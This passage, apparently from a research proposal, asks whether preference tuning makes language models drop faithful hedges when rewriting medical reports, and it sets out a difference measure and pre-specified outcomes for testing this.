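No published study seems to have measured clinicians' decisions in this way for hedges that a model has rewritten. Rabaey and colleagues came fairly close by including an internist, an oncologist and two general practitioners among their six doctors, but asked only which of two phrases sounded more certain.

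### A general dislike of hedges or less attention to the source

A tuned model might drop hedges because it has become less likely to hedge whatever the source says, or because its hedging depends less on whether the source hedges. Psychologists similarly distinguish a judge's criterion (how readily the judge gives a particular answer) from the judge's sensitivity (how well the judge tells cases apart).

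Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applied this distinction to six open models and their tuned versions. When the models judged whether German texts were written by people or by AI, tuning lowered the sensitivity of their answers on average. Simple classifiers could still separate the texts well using the models' internal activity, so the answers didn't reflect information that was present in the models. Tuning improved the answers on another task, judging whether negated statements were true.

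In the two models with a released version from each training stage, the drop in sensitivity came during supervised fine-tuning. Hedges could also be lost at this stage, which is another reason to measure the effect of preference tuning against the supervised fine-tuned model rather than the base model.

A measure that Kou and colleagues devised for dialect could separate the two explanations for hedges. Let g(x, y) be the change in the log-probability of rewrite y, given source x, from before tuning to after, divided by the number of tokens in y. The researchers would use two versions of each source, one hedged (x_h) and one plain (x_p), and two matching rewrites (y_h and y_p), and calculate

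D = [g(x_h, y_h) − g(x_h, y_p)] − [g(x_p, y_h) − g(x_p, y_p)]

If tuning lowers the hedged rewrite's score by 0.03 relative to the plain one for both sources, D is 0, and the model has shifted against hedges in general. If tuning lowers that relative score by 0.03 for the hedged source but raises it by 0.01 for the plain source, D is −0.04, and the model has become less responsive to the source's wording.

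This measure can reveal changes that are hard to see in the text. The tuned models in the dialect study replied to nearly everyone in Standard English. But after adjusting for how likely each reply already was, Kou and colleagues found that DPO favored matching British and Australian spelling over African American English and Singlish in all ten models.

### Which results would settle the question

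The researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter. A reasonable threshold is a fifth of the fine-tuned model's resolution, or about 0.010 in the example with "likely" and "possible". To refute the claim, they would need a confidence interval that excludes a loss of that size, not just a failure to find a significant loss.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Resolution falls with ordinary pairs, and balanced pairs prevent most of the fall | Confirms the claim: preferences about hedges erode the convention |
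| Resolution falls about equally with ordinary and balanced pairs | Preference tuning erodes the convention, but a dislike of hedges in the data is not the main reason |
| Resolution falls during supervised fine-tuning and no further | Refutes the claim for this model, since an earlier stage is responsible |
| Resolution falls only in the positive control | Refutes the claim for this model and these data, although stronger preferences could cause erosion |
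| Resolution does not fall even in the positive control | Leaves the question open |
| Phrases become firmer, but resolution stays the same | The phrases have changed meaning, and the harm depends on whether clinicians adjust |

The second result would point to sharpening toward the model's most common phrase, and recruiting raters who like hedges might then not help much.

Confirming erosion should also involve the clinicians' results, because if resolution fell but clinicians estimated the probability of disease just as accurately, they might be getting the information from the rest of the report. Comparing the version tuned on radiologists' pairs with the one tuned on lay raters' pairs would then show whether the choice of raters matters. If only the lay raters' version lost resolution, developers of medical models would have a good reason to pay for expert judgments.

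Balanced pairs only remove a preference about hedges, so a developer might also want to reward faithful wording. Rewarding hedges everywhere would be a mistake. When Kou and colleagues used pairs in which the dialect reply always won, the model also began to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English. They largely prevented this by adding pairs that penalized too much dialect and dialect in the wrong place. Equivalent pairs for hedges would reward "possible pneumonia" over "pneumonia" when the source contains "possible", and the reverse when the source has no hedge.

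Even so, those improved pairs met only two of the five criteria that Kou and colleagues had set in advance. The gain in dialect matching was 0.173 on OLMo-2-1B but only 0.017 on another model, Qwen3-8B, just short of the 0.02 they required. A result from Olmo 3 alone would therefore be weak evidence about other models.

*Coopshift* (2026) lists seven open models with released base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions that could be used for replication. Most used DPO, but InternLM2 used RLHF, so including it would show whether the result depends on the method. The largest AI companies generally keep their intermediate versions private, so only they could run the full test on the models most people use.
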